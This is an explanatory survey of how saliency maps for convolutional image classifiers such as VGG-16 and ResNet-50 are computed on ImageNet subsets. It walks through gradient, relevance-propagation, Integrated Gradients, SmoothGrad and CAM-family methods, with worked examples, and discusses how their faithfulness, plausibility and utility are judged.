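# Saliency maps for convolutional image classifiers on ImageNet subsets: how they are made, whether they are reliable and how people interpret them

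## Classifiers, ImageNet subsets and what a saliency map claims

A saliency map is a grid of scores laid over an image, one for each pixel or region. The scores are meant to show how much each part of the image mattered to the output of a classifier, a program that assigns the image to one of a fixed list of classes. Software usually displays them as a heatmap, with the warmest colours marking the highest scores. Engineers use saliency maps to find out why a classifier made a mistake, or to check whether it relies on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training images but is not part of the object, such as the snow behind a husky.

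Many methods compute saliency maps, and two of them can highlight different regions for the same photograph and classifier. Ordinary classifiers come with no record of what they used in the image, so the maps can't be checked against one. Much of the literature is therefore about how to tell a reliable map from one that only looks convincing. Most of the experiments use photographs from ImageNet, a very large labelled collection, and convolutional networks, which are image classifiers whose early layers slide small learned filters over the image.

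### From pixels to class probabilities

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes VGG-16, a plain and widely used network. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, such as a photograph of a beagle on a lawn. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the input has 150,528 numbers. Before the image enters the network, the software subtracts the average colour of the training images from each pixel.

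The first layer contains 64 filters. Each filter is a window three pixels wide and three high with 27 weights, one for each colour value under it. The filter moves across the image one pixel at a time. At every position, the network multiplies each colour value by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The resulting grid of responses is called a feature map. One filter might respond wherever dark fur meets light fur, and another to green patches. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on labelled images, so nobody has to set them by hand.

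Filters in the second layer work the same way on the first layer's 64 feature maps, and each later layer works on the output of the one before it. Each added layer widens the area of the photograph that can affect a response. Two layers of 3×3 filters cover a patch of 5×5 pixels, and three cover 7×7. At five points the network also shrinks its feature maps by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block. The width and height of each map fall from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, while the number of maps rises from 64 to 512. Neighbouring cells in the final maps are 32 pixels apart in the photograph, so saliency maps built from late layers look coarse.

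Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input, and here the spatial grid disappears. The last of them gives 1,000 numbers, one per class. These are the logits, the network's raw scores. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

where c is the class in question and k runs over all the classes. Only differences between logits count. If the logit for "beagle" exceeds the logit for "English foxhound" by 2, the beagle is about 7.4 times as probable as the foxhound. A patch of the photograph can therefore raise the probability of "beagle" merely by lowering the logit for "English foxhound", and a saliency map computed for the logit need not match one computed for the probability.

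### The networks that recur

The 16 in VGG-16 is the number of layers with learned weights, and the network has about 138 million weights in all. The other networks that come up often are Inception and ResNet.

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built Inception from modules that apply 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side and stack the results, so that one layer responds to detail at several scales. Their 22-layer version is called GoogLeNet. The name "Inception" covers several networks. *Xception* (2016) lists GoogLeNet as version 1 and two refinements as versions 2 and 3, so two papers that report a result for "Inception" may have used different networks. Version 3, from *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), had a wrong top prediction for 21.2% of images in the 2012 ImageNet challenge.

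He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%) and did worse even on the training images. To fix this, they added the input of each small block of layers to its output, so that the block computes F(x) + x and has to learn only the correction F. With these skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. (He and colleagues call them "shortcut connections", but they are unrelated to the shortcuts a classifier can learn, such as relying on snow.) ResNet-34 uses blocks of two layers and ResNet-50 blocks of three.

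Unlike VGG-16, both versions average each of their final 7×7 feature maps to a single number, and one fully connected layer turns these averages into logits. Each logit is therefore a weighted sum of the feature values at all 49 positions, plus a constant, and some methods for making saliency maps use this fact.

These old designs are still used to test saliency methods. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, tested a new method mainly on a pre-trained ResNet-50, then repeated the measurements on a transformer, a network that works on patches of the image without sliding filters, to see whether the results carried over. The older designs probably remain in use because anyone can download the same trained weights, the earlier methods that a new one has to outperform already run on these networks, and positions in the feature maps correspond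 to places in the photograph.

### ImageNet-1k and smaller selections

The full ImageNet collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most papers use "ImageNet" to mean a subset called ImageNet-1k, which has the 1,000 classes of the 2012 challenge, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. The organisers chose the classes so that none contains another. Each image has one label. In the average class, the object fills 35.8% of the picture, so a map that spread its scores evenly over the image would put about a third of them on the object.

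Computing saliency maps for all 50,000 validation images takes time, so researchers use a sample. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, used all 5,000 validation images from 100 of the classes. Murphy and Shrestha used one image from each of the 1,000 classes.

Some tests require the object's location in the image. *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides this in ImageNet-S, for which annotators outlined objects in 12,419 validation and 27,423 test images, all taken from ImageNet's original validation set. ImageNet-S covers 919 classes and has smaller versions with 50 and 300. It leaves out classes such as bookshop, valley and library, which have no object to outline. Each image has a single ImageNet label, but about 9% of the images in the ImageNet-S validation set contain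 objects from two or more of the 919 classes, so a map that highlights an area outside the labelled object may be highlighting an object from another class.

Other subsets use fewer classes. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 120 are dog breeds, because the organisers replaced 90 classes with breeds in 2012 to test finer distinctions. Stanford Dogs, a separate set, also consists of ImageNet photographs of 120 breeds. Sets of ten classes let researchers train many networks with little compute. Experiments with people often use only two classes, such as kit fox and red fox, because each additional class gives participants more to keep in mind.

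The choice of classes affects what a network has to learn. A network that only separates churches from parachutes could do well by measuring the amount of blue sky, without any filter for steeples. With a few hundred more classes, many of them photographed outdoors, blue sky alone is no longer enough. Similar classes pose a different problem. Szegedy and colleagues print a Siberian husky next to an Eskimo dog, two ImageNet-1k classes that most people would struggle to tell apart. If the saliency map for each dog highlights the face, it may be right about the location without showing what in the face separates the breeds. It could be the markings or the shape of the ears, and a grid of scores can't show which.

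It also matters whether researchers trained the network on the subset or only explained its predictions there. Vandersmissen and Oramas did the latter. Their VGG-16 and ResNet-50 had learned all 1,000 classes and still produced a logit for each one, including the 900 missing from the sample. A network trained from scratch on ten classes has ten logits and different filters, so the shortcuts it learns may not exist in the larger network. An intermediate option is to keep the large network but compare only the logits for, say, kit fox and red fox. The filters stay the same, but the probabilities change because the softmax denominator now has two terms instead of 1,000.

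### What the scores assert

A saliency map is computed for one network, one image and one class, which need not be the class that the network ranked first. Vandersmissen and Oramas computed every map for the true label. ResNet-50 classified 75.6% of their images correctly and VGG-16 classified 71.9% correctly, so about a quarter of their maps are for a class that the network did not predict. Murphy and Shrestha used the true class only if the network gave it a probability above 0.05, and otherwise used the network's top class.

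Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap as a testable claim that ranks the parts of an input by how much they counted in the model's decision. They write about language models, but their analysis applies equally to images. The claim assumes that some parts matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The second assumption fails easily. If a network can recognise a beagle by either its ears or its muzzle, covering just one leaves the score for "beagle" high, while covering both makes it collapse. A map made by covering one region at a time would therefore give both regions a score of zero.

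Saying that part of an image mattered also requires a comparison. The contribution of the ears depends on what the network would have returned without them, but every pixel in a photograph must have some value. Many methods therefore use a baseline image, often black or blurred, to represent missing information, and the choice of baseline can change the map.

Preparing a map for display removes more information. Vandersmissen and Oramas follow the common practice of discarding negative scores and rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1. The brightest point in every map then has the value 1, whether the evidence behind it was strong or weak, so brightness can't be compared between photographs. Murphy and Shrestha keep the negative scores, showing evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue.

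### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

A saliency map can be good in three ways, which researchers have often conflated. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the network used. Plausibility is how well it matches what people think should matter. Utility is how much it improves a person's performance on a stated task.

A saliency map can be plausible, faithful or useful to a viewer without being all three. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with human participants using a network that tells huskies from wolves by the background. If a map for such a network highlights the animal's face, it is plausible but unfaithful, and anyone who trusts it will wrongly predict the network's answer for a husky on grass. A map that highlights the snow is faithful. It looks wrong to a person who expects the face to matter, but after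 a few examples a viewer can work out the rule. A third map might record the exact weight of thousands of scattered snow pixels. It could be the most faithful of the three and still help nobody, because the pattern is too intricate to take in.

Plausibility is the easiest of the three to mistake for evidence of what the network did. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a map fits a beagle well and the viewer concludes that the network answered "beagle" when it answered "grass". Vandersmissen and Oramas point out that a map can also locate the object accurately without being an accurate explanation, since the network may have used something else. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation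 of it would not need the explanation.

Utility, unlike the other two, comes with a task, and the task has to be named. For Colin and colleagues it is predicting the network. Participants study K images together with the network's answers and the saliency maps, and then predict its answers on new images without any maps. A comparison group studies the same images and answers but sees no maps. The measure is a ratio:

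Utility-K = (share of correct predictions after training with maps) / (share of correct predictions after training without maps)

A person's prediction counts as correct if it matches the network's answer, even when the network is wrong about the animal. If the comparison group scores 60% and the group with maps scores 75%, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio below 1 means the maps made people's predictions less accurate.

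A useful map can still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and get better at spotting errors, even though the highlighting had no connection with how the classifier worked. An image method could produce the same effect by drawing a neat patch over the object whenever the network was right.

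Faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. A map of a 224 by 224 image has at most 50,176 scores, while VGG-16 has 138 million weights, so the map can't capture everything about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any such approximation will fail on some input, so it is too easy to refute a method with a single counterexample. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs.

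## Maps computed by passing signals backward through the network

A convolutional network turns pixels into logits layer by layer. Backpropagation can run through the same layers in reverse, from the logit for one class to the pixels, and produce a number for every colour value in the image. Neural network software already includes backpropagation because training depends on it. Many saliency methods use it unchanged or modify some of its rules. Several of the modifications concern the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative inputs with zero.

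### The gradient of the class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, for which importance is easy to define. Its score for a class is S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image written out as a long list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any particular image I₀. The weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score, which together form the gradient:

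w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

Each entry of w is the rate at which the class score changes when one colour value changes very slightly. Each pixel has three entries, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value among them as its saliency score. They expected the pixels with high saliency scores, where a small change affects the class score most, to lie on the object. One backward pass produces the whole map.

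"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested whether its maps located objects by entering them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, after using colour to extend each highlighted area to the rest of the object. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on images with object locations marked. The gradient therefore carries some information about where the object is, but this test does little to show whether the maps are faithful to how the network classifies images.

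The gradient has a more basic weakness, saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0 because a slight change in x has no effect, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Suppose x measures how clearly a beagle's ears show in a photograph. Once the ears are clear enough to bring the output to 1, they get a gradient score of 0.

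### Gradient times input

A gradient measures how fast the score changes with each input, not how much each input contributed to the score. In a linear classifier, the contribution of input xᵢ is its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ. Gradient times input extends this product to a deep network by using the gradient in place of the weight.

A ReLU unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1 has a total of 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. The ReLU leaves a positive total unchanged, so the output is 1. The gradient with respect to the inputs is (3, −1). Multiplying each entry by its input gives contributions of 3 and −2, which add up to the output.

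*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a side effect of multiplying by the pixel values. If 0 stands for black, a black pixel always gets a score of 0, so the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Many networks, including VGG-16, first subtract an average colour from the image, so 0 stands for that colour and pixels close to it drop out of the map instead.

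*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out that saturation also remains a problem. In the one-input example, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so multiplying it by the input still gives 0.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Deconvolution began as a way to find out what individual feature maps respond to. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, chose one strong response in a layer, set all the others in that layer to zero and projected the response back to the pixels. At each layer on the way down they did three things:

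1. They undid the max pooling by putting each value back where the maximum had been. The network had recorded these positions, or "switches", on the way up.
2. They replaced negative values with zero, because the feature maps they wanted to reconstruct contain no negative values.
3. They applied the layer's filters in reverse, flipped vertically and horizontally.

In one case, the projections showed that a feature map responded to grass in the background, although the photographs that activated it most strongly seemed to have little in common.

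Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is equivalent to computing the gradient by backpropagation, except at the ReLU. Backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the image. Deconvolution lets the signal through only if the signal itself is positive, regardless of that input.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built a network without max pooling, so it had no switches to record. Without switches, deconvolution failed to produce sharp, recognisable shapes from the higher layers. They solved this with guided backpropagation, which passes a signal back through a ReLU only where both the ReLU's input and the signal are positive. The table shows what each rule passes back for four combinations of input and signal.

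| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces clean pictures, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient. A small function shows what goes missing:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

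When both inputs are positive, the gradient is (1, −1). The signal reaching the second ReLU is negative, so guided backpropagation blocks it and returns (1, 0). The map gives x₂ a score of zero even though, with x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 1. In an image classifier, x₂ could represent a marking typical of foxhounds that lowers the logit for "beagle".

Smilkov and colleagues compared methods by eye on ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps, but it often failed on images with a uniform background. It was also the weakest at separating two classes in one photograph, such as a cat and a dog. A sharp map may therefore depend only weakly on the class it is meant to explain. Researchers later examined this possibility with proofs and randomization tests.

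### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method for dividing the network's output, f(x), among the pixels. The method treats the output as the starting amount of "relevance" and passes it backward from each layer to the one below. Its central requirement is conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer should add up to f(x).

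Many rules meet this requirement, and some are misleading. In the ReLU unit above, the two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a total of 1. A rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute sizes of these contributions gives the inputs scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The scores add up to 1, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. Bach and colleagues use a similar example to show that conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful.

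Their basic rule keeps the signs. If xᵢ is the value of a lower unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to unit j, the lower unit contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. The total zⱼ is the sum of these contributions plus a constant, the bias. Unit j passes down its relevance Rⱼ in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

A lower unit that feeds several upper units sums the relevance it receives from each. In the example, the unit starts with a relevance of 1, so the inputs get 3/1 × 1 = 3 and −2/1 × 1 = −2, which add up to the output. If the unit had a bias, some of the relevance would go to the bias, and the relevance of the inputs would no longer add up exactly to the output.

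Dividing by zⱼ produces very large relevances when zⱼ is close to zero. With contributions of 3 and −2.98, the total is 0.02, and the inputs get 150 and −149 times the unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues propose two fixes. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε, but loses some relevance. With ε = 0.25, the original example gives 2.4 and −1.6, which add up to 0.8. The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately and weights the two parts by α and β, where α + β = 1. In the same example, the inputs get 1 and 0 with α = 1 and β = 0, and 2 and −1 with α = 2 and β = −1.

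All these maps come from the same unit and the same inputs, so "layer-wise relevance propagation" names a family of methods, and a map is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it. The basic rule gave the same answer as gradient times input, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the two agree in any network with piecewise linear operations, such as ReLU and max pooling, provided that the calculation includes the biases. For ReLU networks, then, relevance propagation differs from gradient times input only when it uses another rule. With α = 1, for example, all the negative scores disappear, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports that this can considerably change how an explanation looks.

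For image classifiers, engineers often use different rules in different layers. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) explains that the input layer needs its own rule because the epsilon rule can't give relevance to an input of zero. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) redefines the contributions so that the calculation never divides by a value close to zero and doesn't require choosing a constant such as ε. Its maps look more concentrated on the object, which is evidence of plausibility. When the network was given only a small share of each image's pixels, it classified images more accurately using the highest-scoring pixels from this method than using those from older rules.

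### Integrated Gradients and its axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which method was right. When a map looks wrong, either the network or the method may be at fault, and a test that alters the image may introduce its own errors. They instead stated axioms, which are properties that any good method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, deals with saturation by computing gradients at many points between a baseline image x′ and the photograph x. With a black baseline, this is like turning up the brightness from nothing to full and recording the gradient at each level. The score for input i is

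IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The integral is the average gradient along the way, and the factor in front is the distance the input has moved.

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with an input of x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from baseline to input and 0 along the second. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient, 1/2, by the distance, 2, to give a score of 1. This score equals the full change in the output, from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1, whereas the gradient at x = 2 is 0.

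Sundararajan and colleagues set out these axioms:

- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline.
- Sensitivity(a): if the photograph and the baseline differ in only one input and the outputs differ, that input gets a non-zero score.
- Sensitivity(b): an input that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
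- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two inputs that can swap places without changing the function get equal scores, as long as they have equal values in the photograph and in the baseline.

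Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the small changes along the path add up to the total change. Completeness implies sensitivity(a), because if only one input differs, that input must account for the whole difference. Plain gradients fail sensitivity(a), as the saturation example shows.

Implementation invariance rules out methods whose answer depends on how someone wrote the network. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

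f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The outputs of f and g are always equal, but at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 the version of relevance propagation that the researchers tested gave different scores for the two networks. So did DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each unit's response with its response to a baseline. Gradient times input gives (3, −1) for both networks, so the discrepancy must come from how a particular propagation rule handles the biases or the division. But the gradient-times-input scores add up to 2, while the output is 1. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, and these scores add up to the output.

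Other paths from the baseline to the photograph also satisfy completeness, which fixes the total of a saliency map but not how it is divided among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues adapted results from economics on sharing the cost of a joint project, and argued that the straight line is the only single path that treats symmetric inputs equally. They concede that averaging over several paths can also do this. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, the straight line gives the entire output to x₁. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each of them 1/2. Both divisions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one of them somewhat subjective.

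Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough to bring the total within 5% of the correct value. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference in output, so if they don't, the calculation needs more steps.

### Why the baseline image matters

Integrated Gradients explains the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the correct score. In the saturation example, x gets a score of 1 with a baseline of 0. With a baseline of 1 it gets a score of 0, because the output is already 1 at x = 1 and doesn't change between there and x = 2.

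Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel with the same colour as the baseline gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it. With a black baseline, for example, the black patches on a beagle's back drop out of the map. If the software first subtracts the average colour from each image, a "zero baseline" is a flat picture in that colour, usually a brownish grey, and not a black one.

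Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero. An output near zero isn't enough by itself, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" was zero, and a map computed from that baseline would contain traces of the microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image for their own maps of GoogLeNet and noted that random noise would also contain no objects. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other options, including the average of the data, a randomly chosen training image and a blurred copy of the photograph being explained. They argue that every method depends on such assumptions and that researchers should report the baseline, path or propagation rule along with the map.

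The path from the baseline can also distort an Integrated Gradients map. Murphy and Shrestha showed this with functions of two inputs. They placed a small bump in the function, far from the point they were explaining, and moved the bump in a circle. The scores changed sharply when the bump crossed the straight line between the baseline and that point, even though the function near the point stayed the same.

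Murphy and Shrestha's 2026 method, Reveal-IG, follows a path through probability distributions instead of single images. It starts with random noise in every colour value, then gradually moves the average towards the photograph and reduces the noise. At each of 50 steps, it draws ten noisy images to estimate the gradient of the expected output. The early steps average over a wide region, which reduces but does not remove the influence of a bump in the output far from the photograph. The method satisfies completeness for the expected output. In the main version, some noise is left at the end, so the scores add up to a change in the average logit over noisy copies, not to the logit of the clean photograph. In their own comparison on ResNet-50, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure and had its clearest lead on measures that use the sign of the scores.

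### Averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps have bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues considered two possible explanations. The network may depend on scattered pixels, or the gradient may fluctuate so rapidly that its value at one exact image means little. To examine the second, they tracked the gradient for a single pixel while adding a little noise to a photograph. The photograph looked the same and the network kept classifying it correctly, but the gradient changed considerably.

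SmoothGrad averages these fluctuations out. It adds random noise to the photograph, computes a gradient map for the noisy copy, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + noiseₖ)

where M(x) is the gradient map for image x and each noiseₖ is a fresh sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. On Inception v3, Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, or about 25 to 50 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. More than 50 copies made little visible difference. The same averaging works with other methods, including Integrated Gradients.

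Smilkov and colleagues found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients in a random sample of 200 images. They judged this by eye, so the result concerns how plausible the maps look. If the network's output really is as jagged as its gradient suggests, the speckled gradient map correctly describes its response to tiny changes in the image, while SmoothGrad describes its average behaviour over nearby images. Smilkov and colleagues present their explanation of why smoothing sharpens the maps as a conjecture and allow that there may be other reasons.

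SmoothGrad can also introduce noise. Adding a random amount to a nearly white pixel may push it past the maximum brightness, into a range the network was not trained on. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to these out-of-range samples and puts their share at up to about 12.6%.

### From scores to a picture

Each of these methods returns three signed numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, which have to be combined to make a picture. Suppose the numbers for one pixel are 4, −3 and −1. Simonyan and colleagues would take the largest absolute value, which is 4. Sundararajan and colleagues, like Murphy and Shrestha, would add the numbers, which gives 0. The same gradient could therefore make the pixel one of the brightest in one map and leave it missing from the other.

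A few pixels usually have far higher scores than the rest. If the brightest colour stands for the highest score, almost everything else looks black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the scores at the 99th percentile, so that the top 1% of pixels, or about 500 in a 224 by 224 image, are all shown at maximum brightness. The cap makes the map readable but hides how much higher the top few scores were.

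Multiplying the scores by the image, as gradient times input does, makes maps look sharper. Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from the photograph, since a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none there. Sundararajan and colleagues display Integrated Gradients similarly, scaling the photograph's pixels by their scores, so a viewer sees recognisable pieces of the object.

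How researchers treat negative scores matters most when they compare methods. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet. They suggested that this is because the sign can depend on the background. The gradient would be negative for a dark ball on a light background and positive for a light ball on a dark one, though both are evidence for "ball". However, taking absolute values makes evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it.

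Murphy and Shrestha measured how much a result can change depending on whether pixels are ranked by absolute value or by positive values only. They added pixels to a blurred image in the order a map ranked them, removed them from the original in the same order, and scored the map by the gap between the resulting class scores, where a larger gap is better. When they ranked pixels by absolute value on ResNet-50, SmoothGrad scored 0.165 and Integrated Gradients 0.080. When they used only positive values, SmoothGrad fell to 0.020, below Integrated Gradients at 0.076.

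## Maps computed from feature maps or by masking the image

Sending a signal back to the pixels gives detailed maps, but much of the detail looks like noise. Class activation methods instead compute a weighted sum of the feature maps at a late convolutional layer, usually the last, where the network's responses still form a grid that corresponds to positions in the photograph. Masking methods hide parts of the photograph, run the classifier again and record how the class score changes. Most of them need only the network's output.

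### Class activation mapping

GoogLeNet and ResNet average their final feature maps before the last layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, based a saliency method on this structure. If Aₖ is feature map k, Z is the number of cells in the grid and wₖ is the weight connecting map k to the class, the logit is

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

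plus a constant, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. The order of the sums makes no difference, so the network could equally well weight and add the feature maps first and average afterwards. The class activation map is the grid just before that averaging:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j)

The average of the map M over the grid is the logit, so each cell's score divided by Z, the number of cells, is its exact contribution to the logit. The map also changes with the class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

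VGG-16 has no averaging step, so the method doesn't apply to it directly. Zhou and colleagues replaced its fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer, an averaging step and one fully connected layer, then retrained the network on ImageNet-1k. The error rate rose from 31.2% for the original to 33.4%. A map made this way explains the modified network, which may use different evidence from the original.

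Zhou and colleagues also removed some late layers from GoogLeNet, which gave them a grid of 14×14 cells instead of 7×7. The share of images in which none of five guesses located the labelled object fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the modified network classified images slightly worse. On the ImageNet challenge's test images, this error was 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues, and hand-tuned rules for drawing the boxes lowered it to 37.1%. As with the gradient maps, these figures are weak evidence about whether the maps are faithful.

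### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to change and retrain the network. In place of the learned weight wₖ they use the gradient of the logit y with respect to feature map k, averaged over the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j) )

To compute a Grad-CAM map, the software runs the network forward once and backpropagates from the logit only as far as the chosen layer. In ResNet-50, the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell of final feature map k, so averaging it loses no information. Grad-CAM at that layer therefore gives the class activation map with its negative cells set to zero, apart from a constant factor that is removed when the map is rescaled for display.

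The map has only as many cells as the layer it comes from. For a 224×224 photograph, VGG-16's last convolutional layer gives a 14×14 grid and ResNet-50's gives a 7×7 grid, so each cell covers a square 16 or 32 pixels wide, respectively. The software enlarges the grid by interpolation, which gives highlighted areas their smooth outlines. Even the position of a cell is approximate. The sizes of VGG-16's filters and pooling blocks imply that a cell in its last convolutional layer can respond to a patch 196 pixels wide, far wider than the 16 pixels it covers. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from the shallower layers of a ResNet were much worse at separating classes.

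The final ReLU discards evidence against the class. If a marking typical of foxhounds lowers the logit for "beagle" and makes a cell's total negative, the map for "beagle" shows zero there, the same as for a patch of empty lawn. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and their maps located objects less well without it. The ReLU acts after the sum over feature maps, so if one feature map contributes 5 to a cell and another −5, the cell looks irrelevant despite strong evidence in both directions.

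Selvaraju and colleagues recover fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog. Grad-CAM determines the area, but the detail inside it comes from guided backpropagation, which can leave out evidence against the class.

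### HiResCAM and the cost of averaging

When the gradient varies from cell to cell, averaging it can put the highlight in the wrong place. For example, a single feature map with four cells might have a value of 4 at the top left, while the logit's gradient is 4 at the bottom right and 0 everywhere else.

| Cell | Feature map | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
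| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a 2 × 2 feature map is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient of the logit with respect to that map is 4 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 4/4 = 1, multiplies the whole feature map by 1 and highlights the top left. If the final layer is linear, its weights equal the gradient, so this feature map adds 4 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0 to the logit.

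Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed skipping the average and multiplying cell by cell:

HiResCAM(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

In the example, HiResCAM gives 0 everywhere, which is correct. The same formula applied to the input image would be gradient times input.

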